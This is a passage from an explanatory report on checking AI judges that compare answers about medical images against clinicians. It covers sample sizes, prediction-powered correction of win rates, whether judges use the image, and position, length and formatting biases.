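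6. Have experts grade answers independently and compare the judges with them.

The team has not yet carried out the sixth stage.

Several faults turned up in the second stage. Gemma-4-31B-it left out 137 of its 8,400 scores, and Qwen3.8-27B gave 671 scores that were not on the scale. Thirty-five answers ran to the length limit, most of them with irrelevant or invented text at the end. GPT-6.1 Sol still rated these 35 answers slightly higher for completeness than comparable answers. Finding these faults takes no dental knowledge, so it makes sense to check for them before asking experts for their time.

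The third stage is less convincing. DeShong and colleagues kept a local judge on a criterion if the 95% interval for its shortfall against the commercial judges included zero. Less data widens that interval and makes the test easier to pass, whereas it makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass. Gemma passed on relevance although its correlation was 0.164 below the benchmark. The benchmark can also be low, since the two commercial judges' safety scores correlated at only 0.34.

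Agreement among judges also doesn't show which of them is right. On the 400 answers from the fully trained models, GPT-6.1 Sol reported invented claims in 39 where no other judge did. These may be false alarms or real errors that the other judges missed. The average correctness score for one model's answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the judge, while no single judge scored the two models more than 0.036 apart. Screening can remove a faulty judge, but only the missing sixth stage could show that the remaining judges are accurate.

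### How many pairs clinicians need to label

The 95% margin of error for an agreement rate p measured on n pairs is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 80% agreement, 100 labelled pairs give a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.16 / 100), or about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 400 pairs, the margin is about 4 points. Halving it again would take 1,600 pairs.

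These figures are for the whole sample. If only 20 of the 100 pairs are CT scans, the margin of error for CT is about 18 points, so the developer knows little about how the judge performs on CT scans. The formula also holds only if the pairs are independent. The developer learns less from ten comparisons of answers about the same X-ray than from ten comparisons on different X-rays.

Measuring how well a judge catches rare errors takes far more data. If a judge catches 90% of serious errors, a developer needs about 96 answers with serious errors to estimate that rate to within 6 percentage points. If 5% of answers have a serious error, clinicians must read more than 1,900 answers to find that many. Adding answers with known errors, as MedJUDGE recommends, takes less work, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

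### Correcting a win rate with a small clinician sample

Researchers can also use pairs labelled by clinicians to correct the judge's result. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 2,000 pairs of answers, with no ties, and picks A in 62%. Clinicians and the judge then both assess 200 further pairs. The judge picks A in 64% of these and the clinicians pick A in 55%, so the judge overstates A's win rate by 9 points. The corrected win rate is 62 − 9, or 53%.

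This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average, it closely follows an older method from survey statistics:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate on the labelled sample − clinicians' rate on the labelled sample)

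The margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( variance of the judge's errors / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N )

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, 200, and N is the number of other pairs, 2,000. A verdict for A counts as 1 and a verdict for B as 0, and the error is the judge's verdict minus the clinicians'. If the judge and the clinicians agree on 80% of pairs, the variance of the errors is 0.20 − 0.09², or about 0.19, and the margin is 6.4 points.

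The judge's 2,000 verdicts alone would give 62% with a margin of 2.1 points, making A look like the clear winner. The corrected result, 53% with a margin of 6.4 points, is compatible with no difference. The 2.1-point margin accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's bias.

The clinicians' 200 labels alone would give 55% with a margin of 6.9 points. How much the judge adds depends on how often it agrees with them:

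| Judge's agreement with clinicians | Margin after correction | Clinician labels needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.8 points | 157 |
| 80% | 6.4 points | 230 |
| 85% | 5.6 points | 299 |
| 90% | 4.7 points | 429 |

At 80% agreement, 2,000 verdicts from the judge are worth only about 30 extra clinician labels. At 70%, the correction is worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by giving the judge less weight when its predictions are poor:

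corrected rate = clinicians' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and 55 + (62 − 64) is again 53%. With λ = 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge's verdicts. In the 80% example, the best λ is about 0.56, which gives a rate of 54% with a margin of 5.7 points. Without the judge, it would take about 300 clinician labels to get the same margin.

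The method assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy, but it requires the labelled and unlabelled pairs to be random samples from the same population. A developer therefore cannot have clinicians label only easy cases, or only chest X-rays when the large sample also contains CT scans. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to handle some differences between the samples. The judge must also be independent of the data, so the developer cannot adjust its prompt using the same 200 pairs. The formula treats the clinicians' choices as correct, so any error they share stays in the result. The correction applies only to the win rate, and individual verdicts remain as unreliable as before.

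### Whether validation costs too much and expires too soon

On a large project, validating the judge takes much less clinician time than the judge saves, contrary to a common objection. At two minutes per pair, 400 pairs take one clinician about 13 hours, or two clinicians about 27 hours in total if the developer also wants to know how well they agree. Judging every pair by hand would take hundreds of hours.

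The objection is much stronger for a single comparison of two models. At 80% agreement, the judge in the example saved between 30 and 100 labels, or one to three hours of a clinician's time. The developer could have asked the clinician for those labels instead. A judge saves more if one labelled sample serves many comparisons, but this assumes that the judge's bias is about the same for every pair of models. The self-preference figures from Philipp and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption. Labelling a separate sample of 400 pairs for each of five image types would take one clinician about 67 hours.

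The other part of the objection is that a validation no longer applies once the judge model changes, which may happen without warning. Philipp and colleagues requested Gemini 3 Flash under the name "gemini-flash-latest", which may later refer to a different model. MedJUDGE tells developers to use a fixed version, rerun a set of known cases regularly and repeat all the tests after an update. Developers can keep an open-weight judge unchanged indefinitely, but a company may withdraw a commercial one.

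The clinicians' labels are still useful when the judge changes. The developer can run the new judge on the same labelled pairs, paying only for computing, and compare it directly with the old one. If the developer tries many judges or prompts on those pairs and keeps the best, its score will be somewhat too high, so a final check needs pairs that played no part in the choice.

The labels lose value mainly when the candidate models change. As models improve, their answers become more alike and their errors harder to spot, so agreement measured on last year's pairs may overstate agreement on new ones. Clinicians then need to label a fresh random sample, and one clinician can label 200 pairs in about seven hours. The developer can use these labels both to check the judge and to correct its new win rate, as long as they aren't also used to adjust the prompt.

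## Whether the judge reads the medical image

A fresh sample of clinicians' labels shows how often a judge picks the answer that clinicians prefer, but not whether it used the image. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a collapsed right lung. One answer briefly reports a collapse on the right. The other fluently describes a collapse on the left, with a likely cause and a treatment. Both texts are plausible, so only the image shows that the second is wrong. A judge that misreads or ignores the X-ray may well prefer the second answer for its detail.

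A judge's misreadings do more harm when one of the candidate models shares them. Suppose models A and B each misread 20 of 100 X-rays, but never the same ones. A perfect judge would give each model 20 wins on the 40 X-rays that only one of them read correctly. If the judge is related to A, it might repeat 10 of A's misreadings but only 2 of B's. A would then win on 18 of the 20 X-rays that B misread and 10 of the 20 that A misread. That is 28 wins out of 40, or 70%, although the models are equally accurate, and testing on more X-rays would not correct this bias. There is little evidence on how often this happens with medical images.

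### Right answers from misread images

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined how GPT-4V read medical images when it answered questions itself. The study used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) quiz that shows a clinical image with several possible answers. GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties checked each part against the journal's explanation.

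GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% without looking anything up, which was not significantly different from GPT-4V's score, and 95.2% when they could consult other sources. But GPT-4V's description of the image was flawed in 27.2% of the questions it answered correctly (about 46 of 169). Flaws in its medical knowledge (8.9%) and reasoning (12.4%) were less common. In one case, it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

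The 27.2% is a rough figure. Some of the flaws were probably minor, since the grading scheme had a category for descriptions that missed small details. When two physicians graded the same 34 internal medicine cases, their kappa for the image descriptions was only 0.470. Physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, so the others may have overlooked some.

Newer models score higher on the quiz, but often do almost as well without the image. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, tested four models in June 2025 on 200 questions that came with a short patient history:

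| Model | Image and history | History only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 94% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 92% | 89% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 90% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 | 69% | 77% | 36.5% |

Removing the image did not significantly lower the scores of Claude 4 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the image may still have helped them. If we treat Claude's two runs as independent samples, the 95% interval for its loss is about −3 to 9 percentage points. Both models answered more than half the questions from the image alone, so they could read something in it. They rarely needed to, because the history usually gave enough information.

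The model o4-mini-high scored 91.5% from images alone, but this may overstate how well it reads them. Zhou and colleagues warn that it may have memorised some of the cases, which circulate widely online.

Results on routine X-rays are similar. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared models that received a chest X-ray with a control that received only text. The control answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, a higher share than two of the models that had the X-ray. On 1,976 questions that do require the image, the models that used it scored between 57.4% and 66.0%, and the control scored 53.0%. These figures average the accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases. LLaVA-Med still gave all its correct answers when the X-ray was missing or replaced, so it had not needed the X-ray for them. On 200 further cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%,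 while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

### Whether judges use the image they receive

A judge needs the image even less than a model taking a quiz does, because it can compare the two answers with each other. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, measured how much the image helps on nonmedical material. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge data, GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed 66.9% of the time with it and 64.9% without. On a harder test set, the image added at most 4 points for any of six judges. Chen and colleagues' earlier runs of GPT-4V without images had also suggested that the image adds little.

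One of their examples asks for the name of a park. Answer A correctly says that the name is not visible in the photograph, while answer B gives a name and claims it appears on a bench. The judge preferred B. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that the image does not show the name. A model that can read an image may therefore fail to use it when judging.

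Zou and colleagues attribute this to the judges' preference for the more informative answer. When that answer was wrong, the judges' accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower than when it was right. The researchers improved performance by up to 9.8% by having the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image, then compare them with the corrected version. This method is riskier with medical images, because a judge that misreads the scan would add its mistake to the corrected version.

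Comparing results with and without the image is a blunt test, because the text alone may reveal the better answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, study a sharper one, in which the text stays the same and the image changes. With an X-ray, it would work like this:

1. The judge assesses a text that places a nodule in the left lung, while the X-ray shows it in the right.
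2. Someone edits the X-ray so that the nodule is in the left lung and the text becomes true.
3. The judge assesses the same text again with the edited X-ray.
4. As a control, the judge also assesses it with a copy of the original saved in a different way, which changes nothing that matters.

grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change with the control copy

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, but a judge that reads the original X-ray well and misses the edit also scores low. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore add a detection test on the unedited image. The judge scores two texts that differ in one visual detail, and the researchers count how often it gives the correct text the higher score. If the wording doesn't reveal which text is correct, a judge that ignores the image can score the correct text higher at most half the time.

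Nine judges also took both tests on charts and other nonmedical images. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision had a grounding score of 0 but detected every error, so the grounding score alone would have wrongly suggested that it ignored the image. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge, did best on both tests, averaging 0.70 for grounding and 0.87 for detection. GPT-4o averaged 0.43 and 0.65, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.20 and 0.50. A judge could reach a detection rate of 0.50 without seeing the image.

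The detection test is more practical for medicine because it doesn't require a convincingly altered scan. A radiologist can take a correct report, change the side of a finding or the level of a fractured vertebra, and see which version the judge picks.

### Choosing between answers about medical images

In 2025, Ding and colleagues tested 32 judges on pairs of answers about medical images. They took questions from five existing datasets and kept those that fewer than three of five small models could answer. Medical professionals reviewed the questions, which left 1,026 covering 13 parts of the body. Twelve models answered each question, and the team randomly picked two answers. Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience chose the better one by majority vote.

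| Judge | Agreement with the general practitioners |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 68.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% |
| MedDr (medical) | 57.8% |
| STLLaVA-Med (medical) | 55.2% |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.1% |
| Med-Flamingo (medical) | 51.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, and with 1,026 pairs a result below about 53% could easily be luck. The five medical models scored only about 51% to 58%. Their developers had trained them to answer questions, not to judge answers, and their additional medical knowledge evidently did not make up for that. Training on 10,000 questions with answers from a larger model raised Qwen2-VL-7B from 52.2% to 57.5%, still well below the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B without such training.

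GPT-4o's overall score doesn't match its scores for the separate body parts, which average about 56%. The groups are of similar size, so weighting by size cannot explain the gap. Llama-3.2-Vision has a similar discrepancy. Some of the body-part scores are also impossible with the stated number of questions. GPT-4o scores 64.71% on one group of 80, but 52 correct answers would give 65% and 51 would give 63.75%. The score matches 33 out of 51, so the team may have left out some questions. GPT-4o's place in the table is therefore unreliable, and small differences between other judges deserve little weight.

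The general practitioners' labels are also an uncertain standard. The questions included eye scans and tissue slides, which specialists would normally interpret. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three agreed on every answer they rechecked, but with only two options, at least two of three people always agree. If the labels were right 85% of the time and the judge's errors were independent of theirs, o1's true accuracy a would satisfy:

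0.689 = 0.85a + 0.15(1 − a)

This gives an accuracy of about 77%. The 85% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that imperfect labels can make a judge look worse than it is. The 68.9% may also overstate how well o1 reads the images. The researchers give no results with the image removed, so some of o1's correct verdicts may come from the wording of the answers.

*Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* compared an AI judge with two radiologists. Preferences derived from the judge's scores matched the radiologists' preferences 79.1% of the time (kappa 0.584), while the radiologists matched each other 85.1% of the time (kappa 0.708). But this was a test of patient education, with separate ratings for safety, language and drawings, and a judge can do well on several of these without interpreting a scan.

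### How wrong is a wrong answer?

*PathOPEN* (Naeem, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a dataset of questions that two pathologists wrote about tissue images from 157 cases. For many questions, the pathologists supplied both a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, which might contain a subtle error or fit a different diagnosis. Five other pathologists used a rubric to rate how close each wrong answer came to being right. Two open-weight judges, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, received the same rubric along with the image, the question and the wrong answer.

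| Rater | Near miss | Moderate miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists | 14.6% | 34.9% | 50.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 43.2% | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.5% | 24.1% | 40.4% |

The mean weighted kappa with the pathologists was 0.114 for InternVL and 0.142 for Qwen. It was lower still for wrong answers to open-ended questions, at 0.054 and 0.104. InternVL gave the same label to only about a fifth of the answers that the pathologists had labelled far misses, and it labelled more than a third of them near misses.

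Only one pathologist rated each answer, so nobody knows how well two would have agreed. Their agreement might have been modest too, because "near miss" is partly a matter of opinion. But ordinary disagreement between raters does not explain why InternVL labelled answers near misses three times as often as the pathologists did. A judge this lenient could give a serious error too much credit in a pairwise comparison. Naeem and colleagues did not test that directly, although their matched right and wrong answers would make it easy.

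In another task, Qwen rated whether yes-or-no questions required the image. It matched the pathologists on 95.2% of items, but about 97% of the ratings fell in one category and the weighted kappa was −0.022.

In the 1,000-case audit of Lingshu-32B for *MedGEN-Bench*, the judge agreed with the three clinicians less closely on the criteria that depend most on reading the image than it did overall:

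| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Average difference on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.595 | 0.95 |
| Match between generated image and text | 0.586 | 0.99 |
| Following the instruction | 0.543 | 1.04 |
| Anatomy | 0.516 | 1.02 |
| Clinical findings | 0.484 | 1.19 |
| Invented or missing content | 0.478 | 1.21 |

These clinicians worked in imaging and pathology, so their ratings are a better standard than the general practitioners' votes. But in most of *MedGEN-Bench*, the model edits or generates an image. Only 1,100 of its 6,422 items are questions with a text answer, so the overall kappa may not apply to comparisons of two written answers about an X-ray.

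The researchers also mismatched images and instructions to see whether the judge's scores would fall. A blank image lowered the score for clinical findings by 2.10 points, but a different image of the same type lowered it by only 0.42. The second drop is partly smaller for a legitimate reason, because a statement such as "no fracture" may be true of both images. Still, a judge that can only detect blank or obviously unrelated images would miss most of the errors that matter when two models describe the same scan.

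Lingshu gave higher scores when it had no reference answer; for question answering, the average increase was 0.33 points. This suggests that it rated some wrong answers as plausible when it couldn't compare them with the right one.

### Giving the judge an expert's report

If the judge cannot read the scan reliably, a developer can give it a radiologist's report as a reference, so that it compares only text. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) uses a pairwise judge of this kind, called NeuroJudge. The model, gpt-oss-20b, receives the reference report and two candidate reports on the same brain scan, writes one to three sentences of explanation, and then chooses A, B or a tie. LLaVA-Med's judge worked from captions in a similar way in 2023, but a radiologist's report usually describes the scan more fully than a caption does.

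AI judges do well when they compare answers with a short reference answer. In *GRASP* (2026), two physicians compared 200 candidate answers with reference answers while looking at the image. The physicians agreed with each other on 179, and the judge matched them on 168 of these (93.9%, kappa 0.87). Agreement fell to 78.3% on pairs chosen because the difference was slight. In ten of its eleven errors, the judge called an answer different from the reference when the physicians considered the two equivalent.

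In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), the judge, GPT-5 mini, received both the image and the reference answer. It agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers, but the annotator was one of the researchers and had no medical expertise, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge reads medical images.

Whole reports are harder. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, tested several methods and proposed a new one, VERT. It asks a model to compare a candidate report with the reference, count the errors and give an overall accuracy score. The researchers used two sets of reports that experts had already assessed. RadEval covers 148 chest X-rays, each with three candidate reports, and RaTE-Eval has 444 test reports from nine types of imaging. The table shows Kendall's tau between each method's scores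 and the experts' assessments:

| Method and judge model | RadEval | RaTE-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| VERT, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.371 | 0.447 |
| VERT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.338 | 0.427 |
| VERT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.329 | 0.453 |
| CRIMSON, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.264 | 0.218 |
| CRIMSON, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on RaTE-Eval reports | 0.185 | 0.578 |

Without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2. A tau of 0.453 therefore means the rankings agree on about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these pairs are reports on different patients, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often the rankings would agree on two reports about the same scan.

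CRIMSON matched three radiologists in all 30 of its developers' test cases, but it did much worse here, with different judge models. The specially trained Qwen model did best on material like its training data and worst on the other set. Both results support the view that developers must validate a judge on the task it will be used for.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help. With GREEN, an older method that also counts errors, Claude Opus had a tau of 0.449 on RaTE-Eval at low reasoning effort and 0.200 at high effort. Combining three models did help, with the best combination of VERT scores and error counts reaching 0.509, compared with 0.463 for the best single model.

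To see which errors the judges missed, the team inserted one, two or three errors into reference reports. The judges found most of the false findings, but when a report had more than one missing finding, they counted too few. With VERT and GPT-4.1 mini, tau between inserted and detected errors was 0.89 for false findings and 0.75 for missing ones. In real candidate reports, most judges counted too many errors when the experts had found fewer than six and too few when the experts had found more, which makes good and bad reports look more alike than they are.

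Tau can also overstate how well a judge recognises medical errors. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) found that agreement with experts' error counts partly reflects the size of the reports and the definition of an error. Longer reports have more statements that could be wrong, so a judge that gives them higher error counts will partly agree with the experts even if it misses many of the actual errors.

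Written criteria can take the place of a reference report. In *NPCBench* (2026), which covers a cancer of the upper throat, gpt-oss-120b used such criteria to judge models' answers. It matched physicians on 81.4% of 548 labels in one sample but 70.5% of 1,013 labels in a broader one. In the broader sample, it recognised only 51.8% of the criteria physicians marked as positive.

### What a report leaves out

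Radiologists report what matters for the patient's care, not everything visible in the scan. Under NeuroJudge's instructions, a candidate report can be more specific than the reference, provided the two are compatible. Suppose the reference mentions "a small lesion in the left frontal lobe" and a candidate calls it "a 6 mm lesion with a smooth edge". The extra details are compatible with the reference, but the judge cannot tell whether they are true. A model could therefore invent precise details without losing a comparison.

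*ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns each reference report into about 100 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a finding is present and where it is. A judge answers them using only the candidate report, and the candidate loses marks for wrong answers. Some questions ask about findings that the reference does not mention, which the method treats as absent, so a model can lose marks for correctly reporting something that the radiologist left out.

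On 100 chest X-ray reports, this method's scores correlated more closely with radiologists' error counts (tau = 0.391) than the scores from two older measures, GREEN (0.315) and a version of BLEU (0.073).

Hospitals have reference reports for past scans, but a developer who asks new questions about an image, or wants to check a model on today's scans, may also have no reference to use. *RadRef* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need one. The method estimates from the X-ray which findings on a list are present, then compares the candidate report's claims with those estimates. It gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the reason for the examination.

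On pairs of reports about the same X-ray, *RadRef* agreed with radiologists' rankings 73.1% of the time when ties were excluded. GREEN and RadFact, which compare reports with a radiologist's text, reached 73.9% and 72.6%. This is encouraging evidence that a program can judge reports from the image almost as well as from a radiologist's text. But the 73.1% covers only 61.8% of the pairs, and agreement fell to 64.3% with ties included. RadRef would also miss any finding outside its list, and its count of false findings correlated only weakly with the radiologists' (tau 0.32).

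### The newest models

Models from late 2026 are not clearly better than older ones at comparing reports with references. *RadMatch* (2026) tested eight judges on a method that matches the findings in two reports. On three sets of chest X-ray reports, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as the much older GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models. Tau varied far more between test sets than between these judges, and was around 0.8 on one set and 0.5 on another. On errors in body CT reports, seven of the judges had a tau between 0.40 and 0.48 with the experts, whose tau with one another was only 0.40. A stronger judge may not be able to score much higher when the experts who set the standard agree so little.

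A stronger model could make more difference when the judge has to read the image itself. As of early December 2026, no published test appears to compare a late-2026 frontier judge with clinicians on answers about medical images when the judge is given the image. The Med-RewardBench results come from models that are now more than a year old, so they probably understate what current judges can do. On charts and other nonmedical images, Gemini 3.5 Flash was already much better than GPT-4o at detecting a wrong visual detail, but that doesn't show how well it would detect a small fracture.

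## Whether judges reward order, length and familiar style

A judge that reads a medical image correctly can still choose an answer for reasons unrelated to the image. It may favour the answer shown first, the longer one, or the one most like its own writing. Nearly all tests of these biases use text, most of it non-medical. No published test appears to measure them on pairs of answers about medical images, so developers don't know how large the biases are in that setting.

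### Order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each of their 80 questions, a set called MT-Bench, twice. This gave them pairs of very similar answers, which three judges compared in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First answer both times | Second answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
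| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers concluded that Claude-v1's bias came partly from favouring whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A". When they renamed the two assistants in the prompt, the model's consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned towards the second answer.

GPT-4's verdicts were more consistent when the answers differed more. It gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but for only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. It was also more consistent on mathematics and coding (86%) than on the humanities (36%). Two versions of one medical model usually write similar free-text reports, so comparing them is close to the worst case for consistency. On the German discharge summaries, judges reversed 17% to 34% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed.

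Nobody has established why order affects the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text, but tested neither. Such processing lets the first answer influence how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. Order seems to matter most when the judge would otherwise rate the answers about equally.

Suppose a judge compares answers from models X and Y on 100 medical images and sees each pair in both orders:

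| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X both times | 30 |
| Y both times | 40 |
| The first answer both times | 24 |
| The second answer both times | 6 |

If X's answer always comes first, X wins 30 + 24 = 54 comparisons and Y wins 46. If X's answer always comes second, X wins 30 + 6 = 36 and Y wins 64. A developer who tested only one order would report either that X is better or that Y wins by a large margin, depending on the order.

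The judge changes its verdict on 30 pairs when the answers swap places, and going first gives X an advantage of 54 − 36 = 18 percentage points. The advantage alone doesn't show how reliable the judge is on single pairs. If the 30 reversals split evenly, 15 each way, the advantage would be zero, but the judge would be just as unreliable.

The strict remedy is to count each reversal as a tie, which gives 30 wins for X, 40 for Y and 30 ties. The developer can also average the two orders, which gives X a win rate of 45%. Showing each pair only once, in a random order, halves the number of judgments. X's expected win rate is still 45%, but the random order adds an error of about 5 points either way on 100 pairs, or about 1 point on 2,000.

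All of these methods stop either model from gaining by going first. They can't show which answer is better on the 30 pairs where the judge reversed its verdict. They also don't correct for any bias toward length or style, because an answer's length and style are the same in either position.

### When swapping lowers accuracy

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of reducing bias, using five judge models and nonmedical text. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, counting reversals as ties slightly raised every judge's agreement with people, with the largest gain (4.7 points) for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same rule lowered every judge's accuracy on 200 items from LLMBar, an adversarial test set in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The drop was statistically clear for three judges:

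| Judge | Accuracy with one order | Accuracy with reversals as ties |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% |

The drop comes from the scoring. Every LLMBar item has a right answer, so a tie counts as an error. The rule keeps a verdict only if the judge repeats it after the swap, so it can turn a correct verdict into a tie but can't turn a wrong verdict into a correct one. Accuracy can therefore only fall or stay the same, apart from random variation between runs. About 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 167 correct verdicts became ties this way. On MT-Bench, a tie can be correct, because people declared ties in 97 of the 400 comparisons.

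The right rule for a medical comparison therefore depends on how often clinicians would call a tie. The radiologist who compared reports from before and after extra training called 60 of 100 pairs ties, so a rule that produces ties suits those reports. But if two reports differ only in which lung they say has collapsed, a tie is wrong. If a judge changes its verdict on that pair when the order is swapped, it is right once and wrong once. Averaging the two orders gives it half a point, while the tie rule gives it none.

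Soumik also reports that position bias is now negligible, at no more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the test behind this figure was too easy, because it showed the judges two identical answers. The 2023 judges also declared identical answers tied, although they were strongly biased between similar ones. On the MT-Bench comparisons, the new rule increased the number of ties from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o and from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Swapping the answers therefore still changed at least a tenth of these judges' verdicts, though some changes may be random.

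### Length and layout

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list in front of the original, so that every point appeared twice. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2.

Judge models probably favor longer answers because longer answers are often more thorough. A model trained on people's preferences could have learned to reward length itself, even when the extra words add nothing. A good test therefore needs some pairs in which the longer answer is better and some in which it isn't.

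Soumik used both kinds. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, on average 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In 25 more pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. A third set of pairs had the same content in two layouts, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one, so 0 means no preference:

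| Judge | Bias towards the padded answer | Chose the complete answer | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.28 if a judge rarely declared ties, so Claude may have no preference. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too high to be due to chance. One of the paper's main claims is still that all five judges prefer concise answers, which these corrected figures contradict.

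Layout had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama. Two people compared 30 of the same pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so they had almost no shared preference for the judges to match. The judges' bias toward markdown was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, so it may also be strong on medical questions. A model that puts "Findings" and "Impression" in bold headings might beat one that writes the same report as plain text.

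A developer can easily correct for layout by removing the formatting from both answers before the judge sees them, but correcting for length is much harder. Suppose two answers about a chest X-ray both report a small nodule in the right lung, and one is 50 words longer. The extra words may recommend a follow-up CT scan that the patient needs, give a definition of a nodule that a radiologist already knows, or describe an enlarged heart that isn't there. A good judge should reward the first addition, ignore the second and penalise the third, but a correction based on word counts treats all three alike.

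Instructions to the judge do not reliably correct length bias either. GPT-4V gave padded answers about ordinary images higher scores even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore length. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4o's padding score from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. The same request raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench by about 7 points, so a change that makes a judge more accurate overall can also make it favor long answers more.

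### Correcting for length and order

A developer can estimate several biases at once by fitting a logistic model to the judge's verdicts. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates, which correct for length after the judging, in 2024. A simple model for this purpose is:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b × (length difference) + c × (position)

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers X's answer. The length difference is the number of words in X's answer minus the number in Y's, and position is +1 if X's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. The terms b and c measure how much the judge responds to length and order. The term a is X's advantage when the answers are equally long and neither benefits from its position.

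In the order example, X won 54% of comparisons when it came first and 36% when it came second. If the answers are equally long, these rates give c = 0.37 and a = −0.21. Setting the position to zero and converting a back to a probability gives X a corrected win rate of 45%, the same as the average of the two orders. This correction is safe because an answer's position is unrelated to its quality, as long as the developer chose the order at random or used both orders.

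An answer can be longer because it includes something useful. Suppose models X and Y answer questions about 100 chest X-rays. On 60 of them, the answers are equally long and equally good, and each model wins 30. On the other 40, X adds a necessary warning that makes its answer 50 words longer, and the judge prefers X in 36. X wins 30 + 36 = 66 of the 100 comparisons.

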